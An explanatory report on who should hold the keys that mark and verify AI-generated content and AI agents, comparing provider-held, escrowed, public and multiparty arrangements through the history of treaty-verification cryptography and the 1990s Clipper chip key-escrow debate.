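# Who should hold the keys that verify AI-generated content and AI agents

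## What a verification key does and the four ways to hold one

A verification key is, in practice, a long number that software uses to put a mark of origin on something digital or to check an existing mark. AI companies now use such keys on a large scale. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-detectable form. By that date, about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, had signed a voluntary code of practice on the subject, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). Marks that are hard to fake depend on keys. The holder of a key may be the company that runs the model, a custodian outside the company, several parties who can only act jointly or, if the key can only check marks, everybody.

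Three kinds of mark rely on keys of this sort. One is a watermark, a pattern hidden in the content's choice of words, pixels or sound. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a language model writing "The weather today was cold and…", which it could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number decides which word it uses. A watermarking system computes that number from a key and the last few words. The reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can test whether a long run of such choices matches it.

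A content credential is a signed note in a file's metadata, the data that travels with a picture or video without being part of it. The note records which tool or device made or changed the file, usually in a format called C2PA. Anthropic attaches one to image files that its Claude models produce. Anyone can remove the note, but altering it breaks the signature.

An agent identifier is a name or number for an AI agent, a program that uses a model to act on someone's behalf, such as by booking a flight or answering e-mail. Each identifier has a key that goes with it. To verify an agent's identity, a website can send it a fresh random number, which the agent or its host signs, and then check the signature. Unlike the first two kinds of mark, which concern where content came from, an identifier concerns which agent is contacting the site now.

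A missing mark proves very little. Anthropic's key gives the likelihood that Claude had a part in writing a text. It cannot show that a human wrote the text, or that another company's model did, because other companies use different keys.

### One shared secret or a pair of keys

Cryptography has two basic ways of arranging keys. In the older one, called symmetric, both sides use the same secret, like two people who have agreed on a password. Most watermarks in use work this way and are called "secret-key watermarks" in this report.

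The newer way, public-key cryptography, uses two numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps one private and publishes the other. The numbers are mathematically related, but calculating the private one from the public one would take more computing power than anyone has.

Digital signatures use such a pair. To sign a file, software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. To check the signature, other software recomputes the hash and uses the public key to test it against the signature. If the test passes, the recipient knows who the originator was and that nobody has modified the data since, as Kuhn, Hu and colleagues (2001) explain in *Introduction to Public Key Technology and the Federal PKI Infrastructure*. The formal requirement for a signature scheme is that an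 attacker who can collect signatures on any messages they choose still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid one on a new message.

The marking key is the secret needed to add a valid mark, and the checking key is whatever is needed to test it. A secret-key watermark uses the same number for both, but a digital signature uses different numbers, and the owner can give away the checking key. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), allows for separate keys to generate a watermark, detect it, read a hidden message from it and attribute content to a model, but notes that in many schemes some or all of these are identical.

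Signatures can't do every job, because a signature covers exact bits and recompressing a photograph invalidates it. Engineers design watermarks to survive that kind of handling. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, found no existing scheme that anyone could check, that nobody could forge and that also survived ordinary editing. Public-key watermarks, which anyone can check but only the holder of a separate secret can make, do exist but have limits.

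### A test on 200 words

A small calculation shows why it matters so much that one number does both jobs. The scheme comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each new word, the system feeds the key and the preceding word into a random-number generator, which splits the whole vocabulary into two equal halves, a favoured one and an unfavoured one. The model then leans towards the favoured half. At the next word the split is different. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, but words will do.)

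In a 200-word text by someone who has never seen the key, each word has a one-half probability of landing in the favoured half, like a coin toss. The expected number of favoured words is 100, the variance is 200/4 = 50, and the standard deviation is √50 = 7.07. A count of 130 would be 30 words, or 30/7.07 = 4.24 standard deviations, above the expected number. The probability of a count at least that high is about 1 in 90,000 by the bell-curve approximation and nearer 1 in 75,000 by an exact calculation, so coincidence is a poor explanation.

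Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their detection threshold at four standard deviations. At that threshold, the test flags a 200-word text if it contains at least 129 favoured words, and it wrongly flags about three in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. Texts from their watermarked model averaged 159.5 favoured words in 200, and the test caught 98.4% of them.

This test requires only the text, the key and the splitting rule, not the model. But anyone who can count favoured words can also look up which half a word falls in before they write it. They can therefore run a different language model, bias it towards the favoured half in the same way, and get texts with 160 favoured words in 200.

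They can even do it by hand. Suppose a writer goes through their own text from left to right and, at 70 of the 200 places, can think of three acceptable substitutes for the existing word. The chance that at least one of the four candidates is favoured is 15/16, so those places yield about 66 favoured words. The other 130 places yield about 65 by chance, which brings the total to about 131, and the text passes. Each substitution changes the split for the next word, but this doesn't matter because the writer hasn't reached that word yet.

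This is forgery, which means putting a valid-looking mark on content that the marked source did not make. The test cannot catch it, because the test measures agreement with the key and the forged content does agree. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) mentions two possible motives, blaming a provider for a defamatory sentence and fabricating evidence of compliance. The key also helps an attacker remove a mark. If all 1,000 words of a text are favoured, an editor who changes 200 of them without knowing the splits creates about 200 unfavoured words. An editor who knows the splits can create 400 with the same number of changes, because a well-chosen change also makes the next word unfavoured.

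Publishing the key would let anyone check for the mark, but also let anyone forge it. How bad that is depends on what the mark is for. Zhao and colleagues point out that a provider who only wants few errors and no loss of text quality can publish the key without harm. A developer who screens AI-written text out of training data might accept a published key, since few people would gain by forging the mark and getting their own writing thrown away. But a court that wants to know whether a particular company's model wrote a threat could not rely on a mark that anyone can forge.

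### Four powers that go by the name of "the key"

People who disagree about who should hold the key are sometimes talking about different powers. There are at least four.

Whoever has the marking key can make a mark. A company normally holds the key for its own output, because its servers must apply the mark as the model writes. For an agent identifier, the key holder is the agent's host or the agent itself, in which case a copy of the key is stored wherever the agent runs.

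The power to check is easier to share. A holder can run the test on request and return only the result, which keeps the key in one place. The results still leak a little information, because someone who repeatedly submits the same text with one word changed each time learns which changes matter. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore advise monitoring the queries. The holder can also decide who gets an answer. Anthropic promised a detection service in August 2026, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the service as a private preview for eligible organisations.

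The mark in the 200-word example doesn't identify a customer, but a provider could give each customer a different key and test a text against all of them to see which one fits. Nemecek and colleagues stress that no outside experiment can distinguish this set-up from a single shared key. Anthropic states that neither its watermark nor its key carries information about users. That may well be true, but outsiders can't confirm it. Testing more keys also produces more false matches. With a million customers, a false-alarm rate of three in 100,000 would match about thirty innocent customers to any given text, so the operator would need longer texts or a stricter threshold. A more open design is identity escrow, in which a user acts under a pseudonym and a designated party can recover the real name under stated conditions.

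Another power is deciding whose keys count. A valid signature shows that someone with the matching private key made it, but anyone can generate a key pair in a second and put a newspaper's name on it. To guard against this, an issuer called a certificate authority uses its own key to sign a certificate, which is a statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. Checking software accepts only certificates from issuers on a trust list. If a thief copies a private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, and software that checks for revocation then stops accepting it. The keeper of the trust list has a good deal of influence without any access to marking keys, because removing one issuer can make the signatures of all its customers unrecognised overnight.

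Watermarks need similar administration, though it gets less attention. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) lists the tasks: generating, storing, rotating and revoking keys, controlling access to them, and recording which key belonged to whom at which time. A text from several years ago can be checked only if someone has kept the old key and the matching version of the detector. *VOW* (2026), a design for private checking, adds a signed public record in which the model's owner commits in advance to one key and one detector specification. The key stays secret, but the owner cannot secretly switch to another to avoid an unwelcome result.

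The best holder can be different for each power. For example, a company alone could sign its images, the public could check them, a court could order disclosure of the customer's name, and an international body could keep the list of issuers.

### Four arrangements and three tests

Under a *provider-held* arrangement, only the company that runs the model has the key. Anyone else who wants to check content sends it to the company and receives a result. The company sets the threshold and the price, and decides who can use the service.

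In an *escrowed* arrangement, the company deposits a copy of the key, or the means to recover it, with a third party. SNIA, a data storage trade association, defines an escrow agent in its dictionary as a party that will disclose the key only to its owner or another authorised user. Escrowing the key to a secret-key watermark carries an unusual danger because the agent can use it to forge marks, rather than to read messages as with a decryption key.

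A mark is *publicly verifiable* if anyone can check it without a secret and without asking permission. Digital signatures, content credentials and public-key watermarks all have this property. The marking key remains private, so letting anyone check marks does not determine who may make them.

A *multiparty* arrangement divides the key so that at least a set number of separate holders, say three out of five, must act together to use it. Older definitions of escrow sometimes include this arrangement. For example, one definition in IT Law Wiki's *Key escrow* has two holders managing the two components of a key.

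A company can combine these approaches by publishing its checking key, keeping its marking key in-house and splitting a backup among several custodians. One can compare such arrangements by applying three tests to each.

One test is whether the holder could abuse the key in ways that others could neither prevent nor notice. The holder of a shared secret can forge a mark, deny a genuine one and read whatever people submit. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company in court over a text that its model allegedly wrote. If the company held the key, the court would have to ask the accused whether the watermark is there. The paper also mentions a patient who wonders whether an AI wrote a summary of their medical record and would have to hand over the summary to find out.

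Another is the single point of failure, which covers two different failures. If the only holder loses the key or goes bankrupt, nobody can check the content still in circulation, a problem Srinivasan (2024) raised in *Detecting AI fingerprints*. If a thief copies the key, they can use it to forge. Guarding against one failure can make the other more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that two custodians each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing what they hold and a 1% chance, also independent, of leaking it. If both hold full copies, the chance of losing the key altogether falls to 0.01%, but the chance of at least one of them leaking it rises to 1.99%. If each holds a half that is useless alone, the chance of losing the key is 1.99% and the chance of leaking all of it is 0.01%.

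The remaining test is whether people in another country have reason to trust the result. Content crosses borders freely, but the company or agency that holds the key answers to one government. *VOW* assumes in its security analysis that the detection service may have an interest in the outcome and may cheat or refuse to answer, which is roughly how a foreign ministry would see a rival's laboratory. With a public checking key, the ministry can repeat the calculation on its own machines, though it would still want to know who put that key on the list.

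## The 1970s and 1980s: checking a rival's data and splitting a secret

Governments faced the question of who should hold a verification key decades before AI companies did. In the 1970s, one proposal for policing a nuclear test ban was to bury American seismometers in Soviet soil to detect underground explosions. The readings would have to cross the territory of the state under suspicion. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on the problem for much of two decades. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) calls the state that relies on the sensor the monitor and the state where it is buried the host, and assumes both are deceitful.

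The monitor has to know that the host hasn't swapped the record of an explosion for that of a quiet day. The host has to be able to read everything that leaves the sensor, because a foreign transmitter on its soil could also send out military secrets. Simmons assumed that the sensor itself was sound and that a cheat would attack only the data, by forging, altering or resending them. No arrangement of keys will help if the host can make the sensor record false readings.

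### From a shared secret to a pair of keys

The simplest design gives the sensor and the monitor a shared secret key. The sensor encrypts each message with the key, and the monitor accepts a message as genuine if it decrypts to something with an expected feature. In an example from Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), every message is a 48-bit number followed by 16 zeros. A good cipher scrambles all 64 bits together, so a host without the key can forge a message only by guessing, and a random guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros. This satisfies the monitor, but the host sees only gibberish leaving its territory and can't tell whether it is seismic data.

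One answer was to hand over the key late. *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (Adleman and Rivest, 1978) describes a proposal under which the Soviets would record the encrypted transmissions and the Americans would surrender each month's key at the end of the month. The Soviets could then decrypt their recordings and confirm that they contained only the expected readings. Simmons calls this kind of arrangement, in which the host can read what the monitor authenticates, "authentication without secrecy." But a month was a long time to let a possible spy transmit, and more frequent handovers created their own risks. The Americans could not give the key in advance either, because anyone who can decrypt with a shared secret can also encrypt with it, so the Soviets could have forged quiet readings. Likewise, anyone who has the key to check a secret-key watermark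 can also use it to forge one.

Public-key cryptography, then about two years old, removed the delay. In Adleman and Rivest's design, the Americans generate a pair of keys, seal the encrypting key inside the sensor and give the decrypting key to the Soviets. The sensor has the marking key, and both governments have the checking key. The Soviets can decrypt each message before letting it out of the country, but can't forge one. Adleman and Rivest concluded that this apparently met all the constraints.

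### Guarding the host against a false accusation

It didn't meet all of them. The Americans had generated the key pair, so they could have kept a copy of the sealed key and used it to fabricate the record of an explosion. A host that really had tested a bomb could therefore claim that the monitor had made the record up. The monitor could trust the data because it knew whether it had cheated, but a third country couldn't tell which of them was lying.

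Simmons's 1988 solution chains two or more authentication systems, one from each party. In outline, a reading passes through a unit from the monitor and a unit from the host, each with a key known only to the party that supplied it, and a record is accepted only if it passes both checks. Neither party has the other's key, so the monitor can't forge a record of an explosion and the host can't forge a record that hides one. Each party needs to trust only the unit it supplied. According to Simmons, an undetectable forgery would require all the parties to act together, every party can read all the data at any time, and no party acting alone can reduce the others' confidence in the record.

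The last property is less obvious. A host caught testing might publish its own key and claim that the record is worthless because anybody could have passed the host's check. If the chain has only two units, the host's and the monitor's, this claim has some force, because the monitor could now forge the whole record. If a neutral country has supplied a third unit, the monitor still lacks that country's key, so the neutral country can still trust the data.

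One party can still stop the data by breaking or withdrawing its unit. This may be tolerable between two states with a treaty, because a sensor that stops sending data is itself a reason to complain.

### A message inside a valid signature

Simmons found another flaw in public-key designs while studying a plan in which the United States was the host. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the American government was considering a way for the Soviets to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes the set-up. Trucks would keep moving missiles and dummies between silos. Each silo would have a sealed unit containing a missile detector and a Soviet-built cryptographic module, and the Americans would pass on the unit's result,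 "missile" or "no missile", with a checksum that the Soviets could verify. Parts of this story are shaky. One reader of the blog doubts that the treaty in question, SALT II, required any cut in Minuteman missiles, and suspects that Simmons was thinking of a different missile, the MX, but the cryptographic point doesn't depend on these details.

Simmons realised that the checksum could carry a hidden message. Ten hidden bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the "missile" answers also revealed which silo they came from, the Soviets would know where to aim a first strike, and the trucks would be pointless. The National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the plan, but Simmons thought this was because of its cost, according to ScienceBlogs.

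Simmons named this hidden route the subliminal channel. The 1985 paper explains it with a single bit. Two secret encrypting keys match the decrypting key the host has received, but the host believes there is only one. A message encrypted with either key decrypts correctly, so the module uses one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The host decrypts the message, finds what it expected and approves it. The receiver encrypts the same message with both keys and checks which result matches the one that arrived. Because every message has two acceptable versions, a forger's chance of success in the 64-bit example doubles to 1 in 32,768.

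Digital signatures could hide far more data without that drawback. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so one message has a vast number of valid signatures, and a cheat can put the hidden message where the random number should go. Simmons showed this for a scheme by Taher ElGamal, and it works even with tiny numbers. Arithmetic modulo 17 keeps only the remainder after division by 17, so 25 becomes 8. In this example, everybody knows the modulus 17 and the base 3. The signer's private key is 9, and the public key is 3⁹ modulo 17, which is 14.

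To sign the message 6 while hiding the number 7, the signer works out two numbers:

- The first part of the signature is 3⁷ modulo 17, which is 11.
- The second part is the number y for which 9 × 11 + 7y leaves the same remainder as the message, 6, on division by 16. (Exponents here repeat every 16 steps, hence the 16.) The answer is 5.

The host checks the signature (11, 5) by computing 14¹¹ × 11⁵ modulo 17. The result is 15, which equals 3⁶ modulo 17, so the signature is valid. A receiver who knows the private key subtracts 9 × 11 from 6 to get 3 modulo 16, then finds the number that gives 3 modulo 16 when multiplied by 5, which is 7. An honest signer might have drawn 7 at random and produced the identical signature, so the host can't tell from the signature whether 7 was chosen deliberately.

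In this version the receiver needs the private key and could therefore also forge signatures. A state that had built the module and chosen its key would already have the private key, so it could read the hidden messages. With numbers of realistic size, the hidden channel can carry as much information as the open one. By 1998 Simmons estimated that the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits, enough for a name and a location.

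In *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt (1988) proposed a defence in which the host acts as a go-between instead of only reading the traffic. The sender proves that a message is genuine by answering random questions from the receiver. The host multiplies each number from the sender by a random number before passing it on. The receiver's check still works, but any message the sender hid in its choice of numbers is lost. The host also scrambles the receiver's questions, which could otherwise carry hidden messages back to the sender. The host still cannot pass off a false message as the sender's, and it has to be trusted only not to help set up a hidden channel, which it has no reason to do.

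The defence requires many rounds of exchange, and the proof convinces only the receiver who asked the questions, at the time of asking, so it can't be used to persuade a third country later. Desmedt also describes a version for lasting signatures, in which the signer and host choose the random number together, but considers it less practical. Neither version stops a sender from signalling through small delays in transmission, which requires a separate remedy.

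Desmedt wrote that subliminal channels had until then left the problem of authentication without secrecy unsolved. In the same year, Simmons declared that there was a complete technical solution to trustworthy treaty verification. Both statements can be true if Simmons meant only the kinds of cheating listed in the 1988 paper, such as forging, altering and resending data. A host worried about espionage needs protection against more than these.

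### Splitting one secret among several holders

Simmons's chain needs every party's unit to work. This is a bad property for a key that has to last for years, since one fire or one stubborn official could make it unusable. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published *How to Share a Secret*, which showed how to divide a secret so that any large enough group of holders can recover it while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

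The method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5 and the owner, again working modulo 17, picks the slope 3 at random. The line is then 5 + 3x, and the secret is its height at x = 0. The owner gives three holders the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14, and destroys the original.

Any two holders can recover the secret. The holders of 8 and 11 see that the line rises by 3 per step, so they go one step back from 8 and get 5. The holders of 8 and 14 see a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step, so they get 5 too. The holders of 11 and 14 see a rise of 3 in one step, go back two steps from 11 and get 5.

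A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Someone who has only the 8 knows that the secret plus the slope equals 8 modulo 17. The secret could be 5 with a slope of 3, or 12 with a slope of 13 (12 + 13 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17), and each of the 17 possible secrets has exactly one matching slope. Since the owner chose the slope at random, all 17 remain as likely as before. If the owner had used ordinary positive numbers without the modulus, the holder of the 8 would know that the secret was less than 8.

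To require three holders instead of two, the owner uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Higher thresholds need curves of higher degree. A real key would be a number of perhaps 77 digits, and instead of 17 the owner would use a prime larger than the key.

In the earlier example, two custodians each had a 1% yearly chance of losing what they held and a 1% chance of leaking it, and one of the two risks to the key, loss or leakage, was always 1.99%. If three such custodians hold Shamir shares and any two can recover the key, the chance of losing it is 0.03%, and so is the chance that a thief gets enough shares to rebuild it. Those figures assume that the custodians fail independently, which three offices under one government, or three computers with the same software, might not.

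Shamir's basic scheme also requires trust when the secret is split and when it is rebuilt, because the person who deals out the shares and the machine that combines them both have access to the whole secret. Later methods let several parties sign jointly without assembling the key. A holder can also lie. If the third holder submits 15 instead of 14, combining it with the first holder's 8 gives 13 instead of 5, and the arithmetic doesn't reveal the error. A correct share from the second holder would expose it, because the three points would no longer lie on one line.

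### From buried sensors to AI content

Treaty engineers kept using public keys when more countries were involved. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a Sandia paper, recommends them for treaties with many members because, with a shared secret, any member able to check the data could also forge them. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification*, also from Sandia, describes a hardware module for public-key authentication. The "Red Box", a device described in *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014), combines secret and public keys so that the host can review the data and redact parts of them without making the monitor doubt their authenticity.

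An AI company's secret-key watermark still resembles the first seismic design. Simmons's remedy was to let each doubter build part of the system. That was practical with a few sensors and two known parties, but millions of people might doubt a picture, and most of them don't yet know they will see it.

The treaty setting made verification easier in other ways. The host could compare each decrypted message with what it expected the sensor to report, whereas the recipient of an anonymous essay has no independent record of how it was written. Signatures worked because sensor data arrived exactly as sent, but people crop pictures and rewrite texts. A treaty could also oblige both sides to keep the data flowing, so any interruption would be suspicious. No such agreement covers everyone who writes or generates text, so a missing mark isn't suspicious in the same way.

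The subliminal channel would work almost the same way in signed AI images. A company that signs images with a scheme like ElGamal's could hide a customer number in the signature, and the signature would still be valid when the public checked it. Desmedt's defence would need somebody between the company and the public to scramble the random numbers. In the treaty case the host was able to do that and had a reason to, but an AI company normally delivers its signed images straight to the customer.

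## 1993 to 2000: the Clipper chip and the failure of key escrow

The treaty engineers let each government keep its own key. On April 16, 1993, the Clinton administration proposed nearly the opposite, a chip that Americans could use to encrypt their phone calls but whose key the government would already have. The dispute over this "Clipper chip" produced most of the arguments that people still use for and against depositing keys with a third party. Some of those arguments don't apply to AI marks, because Clipper's keys kept conversations secret, whereas the marks show where something came from.

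Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that in 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls between ordinary phones well enough to defeat a wiretap. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed the Clipper chip as an alternative that would let police decrypt the calls. The government persuaded AT&T to switch, partly by agreeing to buy a large number of the new devices at over $1,000 each. Export law also favoured Clipper. Strong encryption counted as a munition, which companies couldn't sell abroad without a special licence, but the government would let them export Clipper products.

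*Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, set out the government's case in September 1994. Smid managed the escrow programme and Denning had reviewed its secret cipher, so this is an insiders' account. Denning and Smid argued that court-authorised wiretaps had helped to solve and prevent serious crimes, including drug trafficking, corruption and terrorism, and that strong encryption in every phone would make wiretaps useless. Ordinary callers also needed protection from eavesdroppers, so Clipper offered a cipher with 80-bit keys, which has about 17 million times as many possible keys as the 56-bit standard of the time. The police would still need the same legal authority for a wiretap, and nobody had to buy the chip.

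### How the police could open a Clipper call

Each chip contained its own permanent 80-bit secret, called the unit key, along with a 32-bit serial number and a "family key" that was the same in every chip. Officers from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and from a division of the Treasury watched technicians program the chips in a secure room.

A computer in the room split every unit key into two halves, one for each agency. One half was a random number. The computer calculated the other by combining that number with the unit key using a rule called exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. With four bits instead of 80, a unit key of 1011 and a random half of 0110 give 1101 as the other half, and combining the two halves gives 1011 again. As with Shamir's shares, one half alone reveals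 nothing about the key, but here both halves are needed to recover it. To guard against loss, each agency kept four copies of its half, two of them at a backup site, in safes that took two people to open.

A call and a wiretap then worked as follows:

1. The two phones agree on a fresh 80-bit session key, which encrypts this call only.
2. Each chip encrypts the session key with its own unit key. It adds its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, then encrypts all 128 bits with the family key. The result is the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF.
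3. Each chip sends its LEAF to the other. The receiving chip tests the checksum and will not decrypt the call if the test fails.
4. Police who have tapped the line feed the LEAF into a special machine, which removes the outer encryption with the family key and displays the serial number.
5. The police send this number to both agencies and certify that they have legal authority for the wiretap. A government attorney has to confirm it. Officers from each agency then carry their half of the unit key to the machine on a floppy disk.
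6. The machine combines the halves, uses the unit key to decrypt the session key, and uses the session key to decrypt the call.

Both directions of a call used the same session key, so one person's unit key was enough to hear both sides. The unit key could also decrypt every other call that the police had recorded or would record from that chip. The police had to delete the key by the time the court order expired and send both agencies a confirmation. Denning and Smid describe many more safeguards, such as audit logs and tamper-evident packaging. A corrupt official at one agency could not have decrypted any calls alone. But both agencies belonged to the executive branch of the same government, so people who distrusted that government, at home or abroad, had little reason to feel reassured by the split.

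### Forty-two minutes to a false field

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, got a prototype card from the NSA that added the Clipper functions to a computer. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze 1994) showed that only the checksum stopped people from using the cipher without giving the police a usable LEAF. A receiving chip doesn't have the sender's unit key or serial number, so it can check whether the checksum is valid but not whether the LEAF contains the real session key.

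A LEAF's 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze's card would test any string he gave it, so his program tried random LEAFs until one passed. Each try took 38 milliseconds, and the search took about 42 minutes on average. With 60 cards working in parallel, it would take less than 45 seconds. An ordinary Clipper user's device would accept the false LEAF and decrypt the message, but police who opened the LEAF would find a random serial number and a useless key. Blaze built the method into a program for storing encrypted files, where the delay hardly mattered.

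The odds are the same as in Simmons's seismic example, but a host who sent the monitor a bad message would have given itself away on the first attempt, while Blaze could fail in private as often as he liked. AI detectors have the same problem. Even if a detector wrongly flags only three in 100,000 unmarked texts, someone who can submit unlimited unrelated texts will get a false match after about 33,000 on average, without knowing the key.

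NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, released on June 2, 1994, replied to a draft in which Blaze had put the search at 28 minutes. NIST stressed that the attack did not expose users' conversations and was too slow for phone calls, as Blaze had said himself. The designers had known that users could defeat the LEAF with enough time and effort, and anyone who wanted to evade the police would probably choose a simpler method, such as using a different encryption device.

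*NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (Ferguson, 1994), a mailing-list post forwarding a technical fact sheet from NIST, explains why the checksum was so short. Manufacturers had at first opposed any checksum, because calls on a noisy line would fail if the LEAF had to arrive without error. They accepted one on condition that the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The encrypted session key took 80 bits and the serial number 32, which left 16 for the checksum.

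NIST was right about telephones, because AT&T's device gave users no way to test LEAFs and stopped waiting if a valid one didn't arrive quickly. The weakness mattered for e-mail and stored files, and the repair did little to protect them. According to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the NSA made the production cards reset after ten wrong LEAFs, which only lengthened the search to 46 minutes. A card that locked permanently would have been safer against Blaze's search, but an attacker could have disabled other people's devices by sending them faulty LEAFs. NIST's point about simpler alternatives also weakened the case for escrow, because if people with something to hide could easily avoid the system, it would mostly hold the keys of people who had nothing to hide, plus those of careless criminals.

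A LEAF could even point to the wrong person. *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, a 1995 paper by Frankel and Yung, described an experiment with two real Clipper chips, A and B, that shared a session key. Frankel and Yung wanted to encrypt a new message with chip B but send it with a LEAF from chip A. Chip B always made its own LEAF when it encrypted, so they loaded A's LEAF and had B decrypt instead. In the mode they used, the cipher generates a string of bits and combines it with the message, so giving B only zeros to decrypt produced the string itself. They then combined that string with their message. Police who tapped the line would have found A's serial number and asked for A's unit key.

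The attacker needed an earlier session with the victim and some control over the session key, which AT&T's key agreement method made difficult. Even so, Frankel and Yung thought courts should know that a LEAF didn't prove which chip had encrypted a message. A criminal could use one to frame somebody or fake an alibi. The serial number was a kind of mark of origin, but the designers had made it only good enough to tell the police which key to ask for.

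### Five trustees instead of two agencies

Silvio Micali, a cryptographer at MIT, complained that people were having a "one-bit debate" between unlimited privacy and none. In *Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1993), he proposed that users choose their own key pairs, in ordinary software, and divide the private key among several trustees. The trustees might be five federal judges, or bodies as different as Congress and a civil rights group, and they would hand over their pieces only on a court order.

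Shamir's secret sharing relies on the person who deals out the pieces to be honest, so a criminal could give the trustees random numbers instead of pieces of the key. Micali therefore needed pieces that each trustee could verify without seeing the other pieces or the key.

In the earlier ElGamal example, the modulus is 17, the base is 3, the private key is 9 and the public key is 14. To escrow the private key, the user splits it into 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which add up to 25, or 9 modulo 16, the modulus for exponents. The user then raises 3 to the power of each private piece, modulo 17, to get the public pieces 9, 13, 5, 15 and 16. The trustee who receives the private piece 5 checks that 3⁵ modulo 17 is 5, then signs the public piece and keeps the private one. A registration centre multiplies the five public pieces and gets 14 modulo 17, which matches the public key. The centre can therefore tell,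 without learning the private key, that the trustees' pieces must add up to it, and approves the key.

Four dishonest trustees would know no more about the key than an outsider, since the missing piece could be any number. In this version, losing one piece makes the key unrecoverable, although Micali mentions variants that need only a majority. He conceded that all the trustees might conspire under a dictatorship, but replied that a dictator would ban private encryption anyway.

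Frankel and Yung concluded that "Fair cryptosystems are not fair." They objected to whose keys the trustees would have to release, not to the splitting of keys. In many public-key systems, the sender encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, so only the recipient's private key can open it. To read what a suspect sends, the police would have to obtain the private keys of everyone the suspect writes to. A criminal could exploit this by writing to as many senior officials as possible. The objection is weaker against the example above if two users derive their session key from both of their long-term keys, as in one version Micali describes, because the suspect's own private key is then enough to read the messages.

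Two of Frankel and Yung's other attacks are harder to avoid. Criminals with access to the network could disguise their own session as one between two innocent people. Someone who expected to become a suspect could register a copy of another user's key, so that a court order against the suspect would expose the other user. Frankel and Yung thought this could enable espionage if a court in one country could order the release of keys from another. They thought countries that distrusted each other might need escrow agents both sides trusted, but left open who those could be.

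### The risks report of 1997 and 1998

By 1996 the American government was calling its plans "key recovery" instead of key escrow, and private companies could hold the keys. Eleven specialists, among them Blaze, Schneier and two inventors of public-key cryptography, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, examined the general idea in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1998), a report first issued in May 1997 and revised a year later. They assessed the risks and costs of giving governments secret access to all encrypted data within about two hours, at any time of day, but not whether wiretaps were worth having.

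Any key recovery system creates another route to the data, outside the user's control. Because the access is secret, the key's owner, who is the person most likely to notice a mistake or abuse, cannot watch for either. Employees of the recovery agent might sell keys or give in to blackmail. Abuse might even be official policy, for example if a national police force used its access to help its country's companies. A database of many people's keys would also attract thieves who wouldn't bother to attack those people individually. Two phones can ordinarily destroy a session key when a call ends, so that nobody can steal it later, but a recovery agent would have to keep the means of decrypting the call for years.

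Scale would make these problems worse. The United States alone had over 17,000 police agencies that might ask for keys, and a clerk would have two hours to decide whether a request and its court order were genuine. A thief with a stolen police signature key could use it to request other people's keys. Other governments would want recovery agents on their own territory, certified under their own rules, so companies might have to satisfy several sets of rules at once. Abelson and colleagues wrote that nobody had ever run a secure system of that size and complexity.

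The authors argued that splitting the keys would not remove these costs. Dividing a key in half makes a dishonest employee or a single burglary less dangerous, but it at least doubles the agents' costs. And if the police must have the key within two hours, someone has to build a fast system for collecting the pieces, and the reassembled key is a target again. This is a fair criticism of Clipper, whose managers planned to replace the couriers and floppy disks with electronic transmission. It applies less to a scheme whose custodians can take a month. Much of the report's case assumes that a scheme must be fast, secret and universal, and the authors accepted that a business might sensibly arrange to recover its own stored data on a small scale.

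### How the policy ended

Clipper sold poorly. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it. Clipper required a special chip, while encryption software was becoming almost free. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a better checksum, because of this cost and the danger of a growing database of keys. By the end of the 1990s the government had given up and relaxed the export rules, so companies could sell strong encryption to the mass market without a special licence.

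The fears about wiretaps did not come true at first. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and the encryption never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could often find the same data unencrypted on a computer at one end of the conversation. Those figures are too old to settle today's arguments about encrypted messaging apps, but they show that the police coped for the first decade without escrow.

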